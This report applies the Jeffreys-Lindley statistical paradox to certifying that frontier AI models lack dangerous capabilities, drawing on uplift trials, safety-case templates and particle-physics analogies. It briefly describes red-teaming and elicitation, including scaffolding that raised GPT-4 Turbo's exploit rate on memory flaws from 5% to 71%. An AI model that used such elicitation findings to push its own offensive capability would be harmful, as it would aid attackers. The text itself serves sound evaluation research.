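# Certifying that a frontier AI model lacks a dangerous capability: how a test can reject "safe" while the evidence still favours it

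## What a capability test is asked to certify

When a developer tests an AI model for a dangerous capability, the results can reject the hypothesis "this model is safe" at a strict significance level. By Bayes's theorem, that hypothesis can still be very probable given the same results.

Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, who described it in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, who restated it in 1957. It matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, because their developers run many capability tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model without extra safeguards.

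### The tests and what hangs on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, or help somebody do it, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. An ordinary benchmark only scores a model on a set of tasks. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that the evaluator must also measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, compared with the tools that actor already has. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well and still leave a novice far from building a bomb, because the novice has no centrifuges.

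OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, describes the two main forms of evaluation. "Scalable evaluations" are automated. The model works through a large set of questions or tasks, and the developer compares the model's score with an "indicative threshold" it set beforehand. "Deep dives" are slower and usually need people. They include red-teaming (experts trying to extract dangerous help from the model), outside consultations and laboratory studies.

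The most demanding human studies measure uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model compared with doing the task without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The study therefore produced nine successes, whereas an automated test can produce thousands of scored attempts, and this difference in scale affects almost every statistical conclusion the tests can support.

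Sign-off is the decision that a model may be released or used without the extra safeguards a dangerous capability would require. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release. In biology, "High" means the model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what 2021 tools did. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, an internal committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

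The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice, contains similar rules. Companies that sign it commit to defining risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

So the finding "this capability is absent" is the reason for leaving the safeguards off. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this reasoning the inability argument and observes that it is implicit whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

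The template applies the argument to hacking. The developer first lists the ways an attacker could use the model and focuses on the easiest, since a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. The developer then prepares exercises that stand in for the real attacks, runs the model on the exercises, and explains why the testing was thorough enough.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

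A single success is enough to show that a model has a capability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time. Supplying these things to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when it is complete.

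*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which a test score greatly understated what a model could do. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. A different team then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work. With that scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt, about fourteen times the first score, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

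Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but, with present methods, never a maximum. For misuse by people, that is probably too strong, and they concede part of the point. An evaluator only needs to be better at elicitation than the attackers will be, and does not have to find the model's absolute limit. That is possible in principle if the evaluator has things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but it is hard in practice, and harder still once anyone can download the model. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its framework. The company tests versions that rarely refuse, yet still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

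*Safety Cases* (2024), the paper behind the inability argument, describes capability tests as a conservative basis for a safety claim when the developer can show a large margin below the danger threshold. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, is for example unlikely to cause a catastrophe however cleverly anyone prompts it. The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Frontier models are now close to some of those thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. A sign-off has to rule such capabilities out, and it can only do so for a given success rate, elicitation method and confidence level.

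### The statistics, on twenty tosses of a coin

Suppose somebody tosses a coin twenty times and gets fifteen heads. Is the coin fair? (A model that answers fifteen of twenty two-option questions correctly poses the same problem, since pure guessing is a coin toss.)

A significance test is designed to reject a claim called the **null hypothesis**, which here is that the coin is fair. The **alternative** is what holds if the null is false. In this example, it is that the coin is a trick coin that lands heads three times in four. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For fifteen heads in twenty tosses, the p-value is 0.021, because a fair coin can produce 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and 21,700 of them contain fifteen or more heads.

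The tester picks a **significance level** in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null when the p-value falls below it. In this case the threshold for rejection is fifteen heads, because a fair coin gives fourteen or more nearly 6% of the time.

The rule rejects a fair coin 2.1% of the time. It also passes a trick coin 38% of the time, which is how often that coin gives fourteen heads or fewer. The chance of catching the trick coin, 62%, is the test's **power**. If the null is "this model is safe", the first error means holding back a harmless model and the second means releasing a dangerous one.

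A test with low power often finds no significant difference even when there is one, so that result is poor evidence of safety. The coin test, for example, misses the trick coin almost four times in ten. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlooking a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so uplift trials should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. It also argues that any claim of safety should come from a separate test showing that the effect lies within limits the researchers chose beforehand.

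The p-value of 0.021 is calculated on the assumption that the coin is fair, so it can't also be the probability that the coin is fair. The most common mistake is to read it as a 2.1% chance that the coin is fair. Calculating that chance requires two more inputs.

The first is a **prior**, the probability of each hypothesis before the tosses. The second is how well each hypothesis predicts what happened. A fair coin gives exactly fifteen heads 1.48% of the time and the trick coin 20.2% of the time. The ratio of the two, 0.073, is the **Bayes factor** for "fair". It means that the result is about 13.7 times more probable with the trick coin. (When the alternative allows many values instead of one, the tester averages over them, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand.) Bayes's theorem then says:

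posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The **posterior** is the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data. If the coin came from a drawer where half the coins are trick coins, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior probability that it is fair is about 7%. If only one coin in a hundred is a trick coin, the prior odds on "fair" are 99 to 1, the posterior odds are about 7.2 to 1, and the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 88%. The p-value is 0.021 in both cases.

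In the second case, the result comes entirely from the prior, and few people find it strange once they have seen the calculation. The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is stranger because it can arise even with a fifty-fifty prior.

Hong and colleagues applied both a significance test and a Bayesian analysis to the same trial. For completing the core sequence of tasks, the test for a benefit from the models gave a p-value of 0.759. The Bayesian analysis of the same outcome, which also drew on results from the other tasks, put the probability that the models helped at about 78%. "No significant difference" and "probably some help" can both be accurate here, because a p-value of 0.759 does not mean a 76% chance that the models did not help. On a finer measure, how far participants got through the steps of each task, the probability of some benefit ranged from 81% to 96%. The evidence for uplift is still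 thin, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the fact and its estimate of the effect on the core sequence ranges from a 31% drop in success to more than a doubling.

### Two hypotheses that both go by "safe"

The word "safe" in the opening puzzle can stand for two claims, and they come apart easily.

The **no-capability hypothesis** is that the model performs exactly as it would with none of the capability, for example by scoring at the rate expected from guessing. The **below-threshold hypothesis** is that the model's capability, if any, is below a stated danger level.

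Suppose a model correctly answers 540 of 1,000 two-option questions on a test where experts have set the danger level at 80%. Guessing would give about 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a score of 540 or more has a p-value of roughly 0.006. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model has no capability. But the score is also 26 percentage points below the danger level, with a sampling error of 1.6 points, so chance variation gives hardly any reason to doubt that the model is below the threshold. The same result could be reported as failing the safety test or as passing it by a wide margin, depending on which of the two claims is meant.

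| | No-capability hypothesis | Below-threshold hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the example | true score is exactly 50% | true score is under 80% |
| After 540 correct out of 1,000 | rejected, p ≈ 0.006 | 16 standard errors inside the limit |
| What would make it false | any knowledge at all | enough knowledge to be dangerous |

Sign-off rules nearly always concern the second claim. OpenAI's "High" level and the European tiers are both thresholds. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the claim in statistical form by asking whether a tester can conclude, from the number of trials and successes, that the model's true success rate is below a safety limit. They found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities came from tests with too little statistical power to support the policy claims made for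 them.

Human trials tend to test the first claim, that the model provides no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1.0 means no uplift. A standard test checks whether the ratio differs from 1.0. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. A model with a ratio between 1.0 and 5 could help people measurably without being dangerous, but a large enough trial would reject "no uplift" for every model in that range.

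*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) traces the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox to the use of a sharp null hypothesis, which fixes a quantity at a single value, in place of a range of acceptable values. A capability test makes this substitution when its null hypothesis is "exactly no capability" but the real question is whether the model has too little capability to be dangerous.

This report draws on the statistics literature to apply the paradox to the sign-off of AI models. Nobody working on AI evaluation appears to have published such an analysis, though some have come close. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, another 2026 conference paper, uses priors and posteriors to infer a model's abilities from its task performance.

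In the closest work, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result, with no harmful output in any trial, should shift the odds from "elevated risk" to "acceptable risk". With 520 prompts, and harm rates of 1% under elevated risk and 0.5% under acceptable risk, the odds shift by a factor of nearly 14, which is about as strong as the evidence from the fifteen heads. If both rates are ten times smaller, the factor drops to 1.3, which barely changes the odds.

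Kaur's "elevated risk" is a single rate, like the trick coin's. An evaluator who doubts that a model is safe rarely knows how capable it is, so they have to spread the alternative hypothesis over many possible rates, most of which may fit the results worse than "safe" does. The classic form of the paradox results from this spread.

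## The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox worked through on a capability test

Suppose a model answers 100,000 independent four-option questions on a dangerous subject and gets 25,342 right. A model that guessed at random would average 25,000. Here, "safe" means the no-capability hypothesis that the model's true success rate is exactly 25%.

A guesser's score has a standard deviation of 137 (the square root of 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.75). This model scored 342 above the guessing average, which is 2.5 standard deviations (z = 2.5). Guessers do that well or better about six times in a thousand, so the one-sided p-value is 0.006, and a tester working at the 1% level rejects "safe".

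A tester who gives "safe" a 50% probability before the test, and has no idea how strong the capability would be if the model had it, should raise that probability to about 91% after seeing the same score.

### From the prior to the Bayes factor

To apply Bayes's theorem, the tester needs a prior probability that the true rate is exactly 25%, and here sets it at one half. If the tester instead spread the prior smoothly over all possible rates, the probability of exactly 25% would be zero, and no evidence could raise it.

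The other half goes to the composite alternative, that the model has some capability. The tester spreads this half evenly over every rate from 25% to 100%, so the prior width is 0.75. Counting only chance variation, the measurement uncertainty σ is far smaller, at 137 questions in 100,000, or 0.00137.

The next step is to ask how well each hypothesis predicts the observed rate of 0.25342. If the true rate is θ, observed rates follow a bell curve centred on θ, and the height of that curve at 0.25342 is the likelihood of θ:

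likelihood of θ = 1/(√(2π) × σ) × exp(−(0.25342 − θ)² / 2σ²)

Under "safe", θ can only be 0.25. The observed rate is z standard errors from that value, so the likelihood simplifies to 1/(√(2π) × σ) × exp(−z²/2), which is 291 × 0.0442, or 12.9.

The alternative allows many rates, so the tester averages the likelihood over all of them, from 25% to 100%. The total area under the bell curve is 1, and 0.994 of it lies above 25%. Dividing 0.994 by the width of the prior, 0.75, gives an average likelihood of 1.33.

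The Bayes factor in favour of "safe" is 12.9/1.33, or about 9.7. With even prior odds, the posterior probability that the model is safe is 9.7/10.7, or 0.91. A tester who was already 90% sure it was safe multiplies prior odds of 9 to 1 by 9.7 and gets a posterior of 0.99.

Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, derives the general rule:

Bayes factor for safe ∝ (prior width / measurement uncertainty) × exp(−z²/2)

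The constant of proportionality depends on the shape of the prior. It is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, for a flat prior like this one, and 1 for a bell-shaped prior centred on the null, with its standard deviation as the prior width. The rule holds whenever the prior is much wider than the measurement uncertainty.

Counting scores gives the same answer without any curves. A guesser gets exactly 25,342 about once in 7,700 tests. Under the alternative, that the model has a capability of unknown size, the roughly 75,000 possible scores above 25,000 are all about equally likely, so it gets exactly 25,342 about once in 75,000 tests. The score is unlikely either way, but nearly ten times more likely if the model is guessing.

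This result depends on knowing the exact score. Suppose the tester learned only that the model had scored 25,342 *or more*. Guessers do that 0.6% of the time and models drawn from the alternative 99.5% of the time, so this would count against "safe" by about 160 to 1. But the tester knows that the score is at the very bottom of this range, where guessers are relatively common and capable models are rare. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, traced the whole conflict to the difference between a p-value, which measures an area under a curve, and a Bayesian calculation, which uses the curve's height at one point.

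### One good rival among many bad ones

Of the rates in the alternative, the observed rate of 25.342% predicts the score best. The score is exp(z²/2), or about 23, times as likely at that rate as under guessing. A tester who compares "safe" with that rate alone rejects "safe", as they would using the p-value, but one who averages over all the rates in the alternative favours "safe" by almost ten to one.

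The average is so low because hardly any of the rates in the alternative fit the score. A true rate of 27% would produce about 27,000 correct answers, 1,658 more than the model got, while guessing would produce about 25,000, only 342 fewer than it got. Guessing predicts the score better than every rate above about 25.7%, and those rates make up 99% of the alternative's 75-point range.

Physicists and statisticians call the resulting penalty the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Here it is about 1/218, meaning that the alternative's average likelihood is its best likelihood divided by 218. The penalty outweighs the best rival's advantage of 23 (22.6 before rounding), and dividing 218 by 22.6 gives the Bayes factor again.

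The penalty on the alternative can be defended because the tester can identify the best-fitting rate only after seeing the score. Whatever a model scores above 25%, some rate in the alternative fits perfectly, so a comparison with the best-fitting rate could never favour "safe". *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) recounts that Jeffreys's remedy was to allow for this selection, which averaging over the prior does automatically. The drawback is that the result then depends on the width of the prior, which the tester chose.

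The statistician Jack Good made the point to people who distrust priors by asking them to name any single rival to a fair coin, such as a coin that lands heads 57% of the time. Whatever rival they named, he could choose a number of tosses so large that a result with p = 0.01 would lie much closer to 50% than to the rival. In Wagenmakers and Ly's version, the coin gives 8,517 heads in 16,700 tosses, or 51%. The p-value is just under 0.01, yet the result fits a fair coin far better than a 57% coin.

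A test between two exact values, like the fair coin against the trick coin, doesn't produce the paradox. If the only alternative to guessing were a true rate of 27%, its average likelihood would equal its best likelihood, because there would be only one rate to average over. The data would then favour guessing by a factor of around 10^29.

A p-value of 0.006 against guessing could still mislead someone who looked at nothing else. But when both hypotheses are exact values, the tester can calculate a p-value against each, and would find the score 2.5 standard errors from guessing and nearly 12 from the rival. Cousins points out that a physicist who saw both misfits would start to doubt both hypotheses. In the paradox, the tester has no such reason to doubt the alternative, because it always contains a rate that fits the score.

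### The same p-value on longer tests

The measurement uncertainty σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If z stays the same, so does exp(−z²/2), and only the ratio of the prior width to σ changes. The Bayes factor in favour of "safe" therefore grows with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions doubles it.

This is how the example looks at other lengths, with the score chosen each time to give z of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.006:

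| Questions | Correct answers | Share correct | Bayes factor for safe | Posterior from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 284 | 28.4% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 2,608 | 26.1% | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 25,342 | 25.3% | 9.7 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 251,081 | 25.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,503,420 | 25.03% | 97 | 0.99 |

This is mostly because the score has to be closer to 25% on a longer test to give the same p-value. A slightly capable model could score 28.4%, but it would score 25.03% only if its capability fell in a very narrow part of the range.

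A tester who wants the same strength of evidence at every test length must therefore require a larger z on longer tests. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the z at which the Bayes factor equals 1, meaning the result doesn't change the odds. With the paper's prior, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, this cutoff is 2.25 at 100 observations, 2.71 at 1,000 and 3.46 (a p-value of 0.0005) at 100,000. The usual cutoff for a two-sided test at the 5% level is 1.96 at every sample size.

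In one example, a test with 1,000 observations gives z = 1.96. The p-value is 0.05, so many researchers would report an effect, but the Bayes factor is about 5.8 in favour of no effect. On very small samples, the Bayesian test can be the less strict of the two. With five observations, its cutoff is only 1.43, compared with the usual 1.96.

For the flat prior on the four-option test, the cutoff at 100,000 questions is 3.28, which corresponds to a score of 25,450. Any score between 25,000 and 25,450 makes "safe" more probable than it was before the test. In 1936, Jeffreys published a cutoff of 3.33 for the same number of observations, using a different prior. These cutoffs are so close because they depend on the prior width only through the square root of a logarithm. The choice of prior therefore has little effect on the cutoff, but it matters more for the Bayes factor, which is directly proportional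 to the prior width.

Testers can raise the cutoff without becoming Bayesians. In 1953 Egon Pearson, who founded the standard theory of hypothesis testing with Jerzy Neyman, called it "quite legitimate" to lower the significance level as the sample grows, because a long test has more power than it needs. The conflict is sharpest for testers who keep the level at 5% or 1% out of habit.

### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

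Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, gave essentially the same formula in his 1939 book *Theory of Probability* and noted that the critical z rises with the number of observations. He had been making the point since 1935. Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through 16 of his articles and two of his books, contrary to the common belief that he mentioned the paradox only in passing.

He also knew of a real case, in which measurements of the orbit of Venus showed an excess motion that, if genuine, contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. The excess was 3.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0004, but it came from 12,319 observations. Wagenmakers and Ly put the Bayes factor at about 6 in favour of no real excess.

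The astronomer Arthur Eddington had already dismissed the anomaly on other grounds, because it was the largest of fifteen similar quantities. Jeffreys calculated that the chance of at least one of the fifteen deviating that far was 0.006, the same p-value as in the capability test. In 1937 he asked Ronald Fisher, the leading advocate of significance tests, whether any statistician had ever accepted so large a deviation as random. Fisher deferred to Eddington on the astronomy but replied that 0.006 was "amply small enough to claim significance".

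Jeffreys didn't press the disagreement. He thought the two methods would very rarely lead to opposite decisions, and that both sides would feel some doubt when they did. Lindley's 1957 article made the paradox famous by stressing how large the disagreement could become. However small the null's prior probability, there is a sample size at which a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null has a posterior probability of 95%.

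One of Lindley's examples is close to a capability test. In a series of telepathy experiments, a subject without telepathic powers would guess correctly one time in five. Starting from even odds, Lindley calculated that a result just significant at the 5% level would leave belief unchanged after 48 guesses. To raise the probability of "no telepathy" to 95% would take about 16,000. (The article gives 1,600, but its own table implies ten times as many.)

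In a telepathy experiment, a Mrs Stewart made 37,100 guesses and got 9,410 right. That is 26 standard deviations above chance, and Lindley put the posterior probability of "no telepathy" at around 10^−140. When the departure from chance is that large, whatever its cause, a significance test and Bayes's theorem agree. The paradox concerns only results a few standard errors from the null.

Lindley's formula mistakenly left out the width of the prior, and Maurice Bartlett corrected this within the year. The omission didn't affect Lindley's numerical examples, but the correction showed that if the tester makes the prior wider and wider, the posterior probability of the null approaches 1 whatever the data are. Bartlett called this a "silly answer", and Jeffreys had warned about it in 1935.

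The evidence can come to favour "safe" either because there is more data at a fixed p-value or because the prior is vaguer for the same data. Later writers often failed to distinguish the two. *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) reserves the name "paradox" for the first effect and calls the second Bartlett's anomaly.

On the four-option test, a score of 25,342 gives a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favour of "safe" when the prior is spread only over success rates from 25% to 35%. Extending that range up to 100% raises the Bayes factor to 9.7 with the same data. The range can't extend further, because no success rate can exceed 100%, but the number of questions has no upper limit.

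Lovric supports his reading by noting that Lindley's formula has no term for the prior width. This is weak evidence, because the term was missing by mistake. The distinction is useful all the same. Running more questions is a matter of money and time, whereas the prior width is a judgement, and Lovric warns that an analyst could "prove" any null hypothesis by choosing a vague enough prior. (Some statisticians would tie the prior to the size of the test. With a prior built to be indifferent to sample size, *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) finds that the dependence on sample size vanishes.)

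Lovric calculates the smallest sample that can produce a conflict as stark as the one Lindley described, in which a result has a p-value of, say, 5% but the null has a posterior probability of 95%, starting from even odds. In both versions below, the prior width equals the standard deviation of a single observation.

| Two-sided p-value | Posterior for the null | Observations, flat prior | Observations, bell-shaped prior |
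|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 105,685 | 16,816 |
| 1% | 99% | 46.9 million | 7.5 million |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 657 million | 105 million |

Lovric prints 2,195,961 for the bell-shaped prior at 1%, but solving the equation gives about 7.46 million, the figure used here. The formula he prints for that column is also inverted, so it gives the Bayes factor for the alternative instead of the null. His other entries are correct to within rounding.

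By this strict standard, a score of 25,342 out of 100,000 is not a full case of the paradox. With a p-value of 0.006, the full paradox requires a posterior probability of 0.994 for "safe", which would take roughly 27 million questions on the four-option test. Few capability tests will ever be that long. The milder conflict, where a significant result makes "safe" more probable than before, begins at about a thousand questions for this p-value, and automated tests easily reach that length.

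### What Spanos, Sprenger and Robert think went wrong

Statisticians and philosophers agree on the mathematics. They disagree about which method, if either, the paradox discredits.

The econometrician Aris Spanos blames the paradox on the step from a test result to a claim about evidence. *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Spanos, 2019) describes two fallacies. In the fallacy of rejection, a tester takes a small p-value as evidence for a substantial effect, even though a very sensitive test will detect trivial effects too. In the fallacy of acceptance, a tester takes a failure to reject the null as evidence that it is true. Spanos thinks reasoning from the Bayes factor involves the second fallacy.

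Spanos takes his example from an imaginary particle experiment with 527,135 collisions. Theory predicts that exactly one fifth will be of a certain type, but the count is 106,298, which is three standard errors above the prediction. With a flat prior, the Bayes factor is 8.1 in favour of the theory. Yet the best-fitting proportion, 0.20165, makes the count 89 times as probable as 0.2 does, and every proportion between 0.2 and about 0.2033 also fits better than 0.2. Spanos asks how the data can then be good evidence for 0.2 in particular.

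His remedy is a measure called severity. For a claim such as "the true rate is above 26%", severity is the probability of a less extreme result than the one observed if the true rate were only 26%. If that probability is high, the claim has passed a severe test. On the four-option test, the claim that the model's rate is above 25.17% has a severity of 0.9, but the claim that it is above 26% has a severity of practically zero. So the tester may reject "exactly 25%" and still have no grounds for believing that the model can do appreciably better than guess.

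Christian Robert's *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) answers an earlier version of this argument. Robert finds it unsurprising that other values fit better than the null, because those values are selected using the data and would change if the experiment were repeated, whereas the null value was chosen in advance on theoretical grounds. He also objects that severity requires two judgements from the user. The first is a severity threshold, such as 0.9, which is no less arbitrary than a significance level. The second is a decision about which discrepancies matter, which implicitly brings in how serious each error would be.

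The second objection is weaker for capability tests than for physics. A developer who has set a danger level has already decided which discrepancies matter, and can use severity to compare the test result with that level. The first objection stands, since the theory gives no reason to choose 0.9 over another value.

Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, proposes that we stop asking whether the null hypothesis is true. His example is a test of extrasensory perception with 104,490,000 trials, each with a 50% chance of success by chance alone. The subjects succeeded 52,263,471 times, or 50.018% of the time, and *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* repeats these numbers. The result is 3.6 standard errors above 50%, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003 (Robert's article prints 0.003), but the Bayes factor is 12 in favour of pure chance.

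Sprenger's proposal, as Robert describes it, replaces the Bayes factor with a score for the predictive accuracy lost by acting as if the null were true. The tester averages how much better the rates that remain plausible after the data predict a new observation than the null does, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is about 0.00004 per question for the model with 25,342 correct answers, and would be about 0.67 for a model whose true rate was 80%. Treating the first model as a guesser therefore loses almost no predictive accuracy, whether or not its rate is exactly 25%.

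Robert likes the measure, partly because using it doesn't commit anyone to the null being true. He objects that the theory supplies no cutoff for how large a loss is too large. Such a cutoff is hard to choose on a scale of average log-likelihoods, and a sign-off committee would find it easier to argue about a success rate.

Robert argues that the paradox describes a situation that doesn't occur. Its mathematics hold z fixed while the sample grows without limit, but z actually varies at random around zero if the null is true, and grows with the sample and soon exceeds any cutoff if the null is false. A Bayes factor therefore eventually settles on the right hypothesis, and so does a significance test if the tester lowers the significance level as the sample grows. Robert's lasting lesson is that vague priors are dangerous in tests of a sharp null.

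Lovric replies that this lesson concerns Bartlett's anomaly, and that the paradox survives with a prior of fixed, sensible width. He would remove the paradox by replacing the sharp null with a range. Wagenmakers and Ly add that the conflict also arises within Bayesian inference, not only between Bayesians and frequentists. They construct data sets of 20, 82 and 332 observations. In each, a Bayesian who assumes that an effect exists is 98% sure it is positive. Yet the Bayes factor is 2 to 1 in favour of an effect in the smallest data set, even in the middle one, and 2 to 1 against in the largest. One person can therefore consistently believe that an effect is probably absent and that, if present, it is almost certainly positive.

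In the later *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (Robert, 2022), Robert comes close to Jeffreys's practical conclusion, accepting that the bound for rejecting a null can't remain a constant multiple of the standard error as the sample grows.

Jeffreys's point about how z behaves does affect how often a developer will meet the problem. On the test with 100,000 questions, a tester at the 1% level rejects "safe" at scores of 25,319 or more, while the Bayes factor favours "safe" up to about 25,450. A guessing model scores in that range slightly less than 1% of the time, and a model drawn from the flat alternative does so about 0.2% of the time. Jeffreys was therefore right that opposite decisions are very rare on a single test, but a developer who ran a hundred independent tests of this length on models with no capability should expect about one such conflict.

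## Why particle physics has sharp null hypotheses

Particle physicists often test the hypothesis that some quantity is exactly zero, or too close to zero for any instrument to detect the difference, and many of them believe it. Cousins, an experimental physicist, wrote his 2014 paper partly for statisticians who consider the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox irrelevant because they think nobody believes such hypotheses.

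### Three scales in order

Cousins reduces the paradox to a condition on three numbers, all in the units of the quantity under test. They are the width of the null hypothesis (the range of values that count as "no effect"), the measurement uncertainty and the prior width. The paradox can arise when

width of the null ≪ measurement uncertainty ≪ prior width

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". If the null is that narrow, the measurement can't separate the values inside it, so the tester may treat it as a single point. If the prior is that wide, the Ockham penalty on the alternative is heavy.

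Sample size doesn't appear in the condition. Either a longer test or a better detector reduces the measurement uncertainty. In a large physics experiment, it is often unclear what counts as the "number of observations", because the final uncertainty combines the events of interest with many separate calibration measurements. The uncertainty also doesn't have to shrink towards zero, which weakens Robert's complaint that the paradox depends on an unrealistic limit.

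Cousins's main example is a 1980s search for long-lived neutral kaons, a type of unstable particle, decaying into an electron and a muon. A muon is similar to an electron but heavier. Earlier work had credibly ruled out rates of one in 10^8 kaon decays or higher, and the new search aimed to reach one in 10^12. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles and their forces, forbade the decay at that level. An extended version, in which neutrinos change type, allowed it at most about once in 10^17 decays. That was far too rare to detect, so Cousins counts it as part of the null hypothesis.

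| | Width of the null | Measurement uncertainty | Prior width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaon decay (share of all decays) | 10^−17 | 10^−12 | 10^−8 |
| Proton decay (per proton per year) | practically 0 | 10^−32 | 10^−28 |
| Four-option capability test (success rate) | 0, by assumption | 0.00137 | 0.75 |

Suppose the kaon search had found an excess of four standard errors, which chance alone produces about once in 32,000 tries. With bell-shaped errors and a prior spread evenly from zero to 10^−8, the Bayes factor would still favour no new force by 1.3 to 1. An excess of five standard errors would favour a new force by about 67 to 1. But Cousins had given a new force only a 1% chance beforehand, and anyone who started from 1% would still be about 60% sure after the five-standard-error result that there was none.

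The prior width is the weakest of the three numbers. Cousins calls it hard to define and notes that many physicists think in orders of magnitude, so a rate between 10^−12 and 10^−11 seems as plausible as one between 10^−9 and 10^−8. If the prior is spread evenly across orders of magnitude from 10^−17 to 10^−8, the same excess of four standard errors counts against the null by nearly 100 to 1. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) argues that no choice of prior width avoids this kind of reversal, because the reversal point comes from the structure of the Bayes factor.

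The kaon searches did not find the forbidden decay. A later experiment at Brookhaven, described in *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, saw no instances of it and put its rate below 4.7 × 10^−12. According to *Rare Kaon Decays*, nobody planned a more sensitive search, because ordinary decays that mimic the forbidden one would probably limit any search to rates above about 10^−13.

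Proton decay is a more extreme case. In the Standard Model the proton is stable, except for a process that Gerard 't Hooft pointed out in 1976, whose rate contains a factor of about 10^−187. Some theories that unify the forces predict much faster decay, with an average proton lifetime of about 10^31 to 10^33 years. Physicists can look for this decay by watching nearly 10^34 protons, in many kilotons of water, for several years.

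Physicists are still looking for proton decay. In *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p→μ⁺π⁰π⁰*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) found one candidate event for each of these two kinds of decay in data from Super-Kamiokande, a 50-kiloton water detector in Japan. This is compatible with the expected background. They concluded that a proton would take at least 7.2 × 10^33 years on average to decay in the first way and at least 4.5 × 10^33 years in the second.

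### Why physicists believe an exact null

Physicists know that the Standard Model is incomplete. For instance, it doesn't explain why there are three generations of quarks and leptons (the basic particles of matter). Cousins says that when physicists call the model true, they mean that it is the correct limit of whatever theory comes next.

Newton's mechanics is true in this sense. His formula for kinetic energy, p²/2m for momentum p and mass m, is the first term of the series for kinetic energy in Einstein's relativity. Whatever error we are willing to tolerate, Newton's formula stays within it at low enough speeds. We have no such guarantee for an approximation that merely happens to fit the data.

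The record also supports the belief. When Cousins wrote, hundreds of searches for physics beyond the Standard Model had failed to reject the model, and physicists routinely publish such failures in leading journals. He adds that when a quantity can't be negative and its true value is close to zero, measurement error should push about half of the unbiased estimates below zero. Cousins thinks the field's many negative estimates are better explained by its null hypotheses having tended to be true, or almost so, than by bad measurement.

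Even a tiny departure from these nulls would matter, because a very rare event can be the first trace of a particle too heavy for any accelerator to make. Forces act through the exchange of particles, and when the exchanged particle is much heavier than the available energy allows, the chance of an interaction is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its mass. A search that is 10,000 times more sensitive can therefore detect the effects of particles ten times heavier. *A straw drift chamber spectrometer for studies of rare kaon decays* puts the mass reach of the Brookhaven search at about 200 TeV, while the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at 13.6 TeV.

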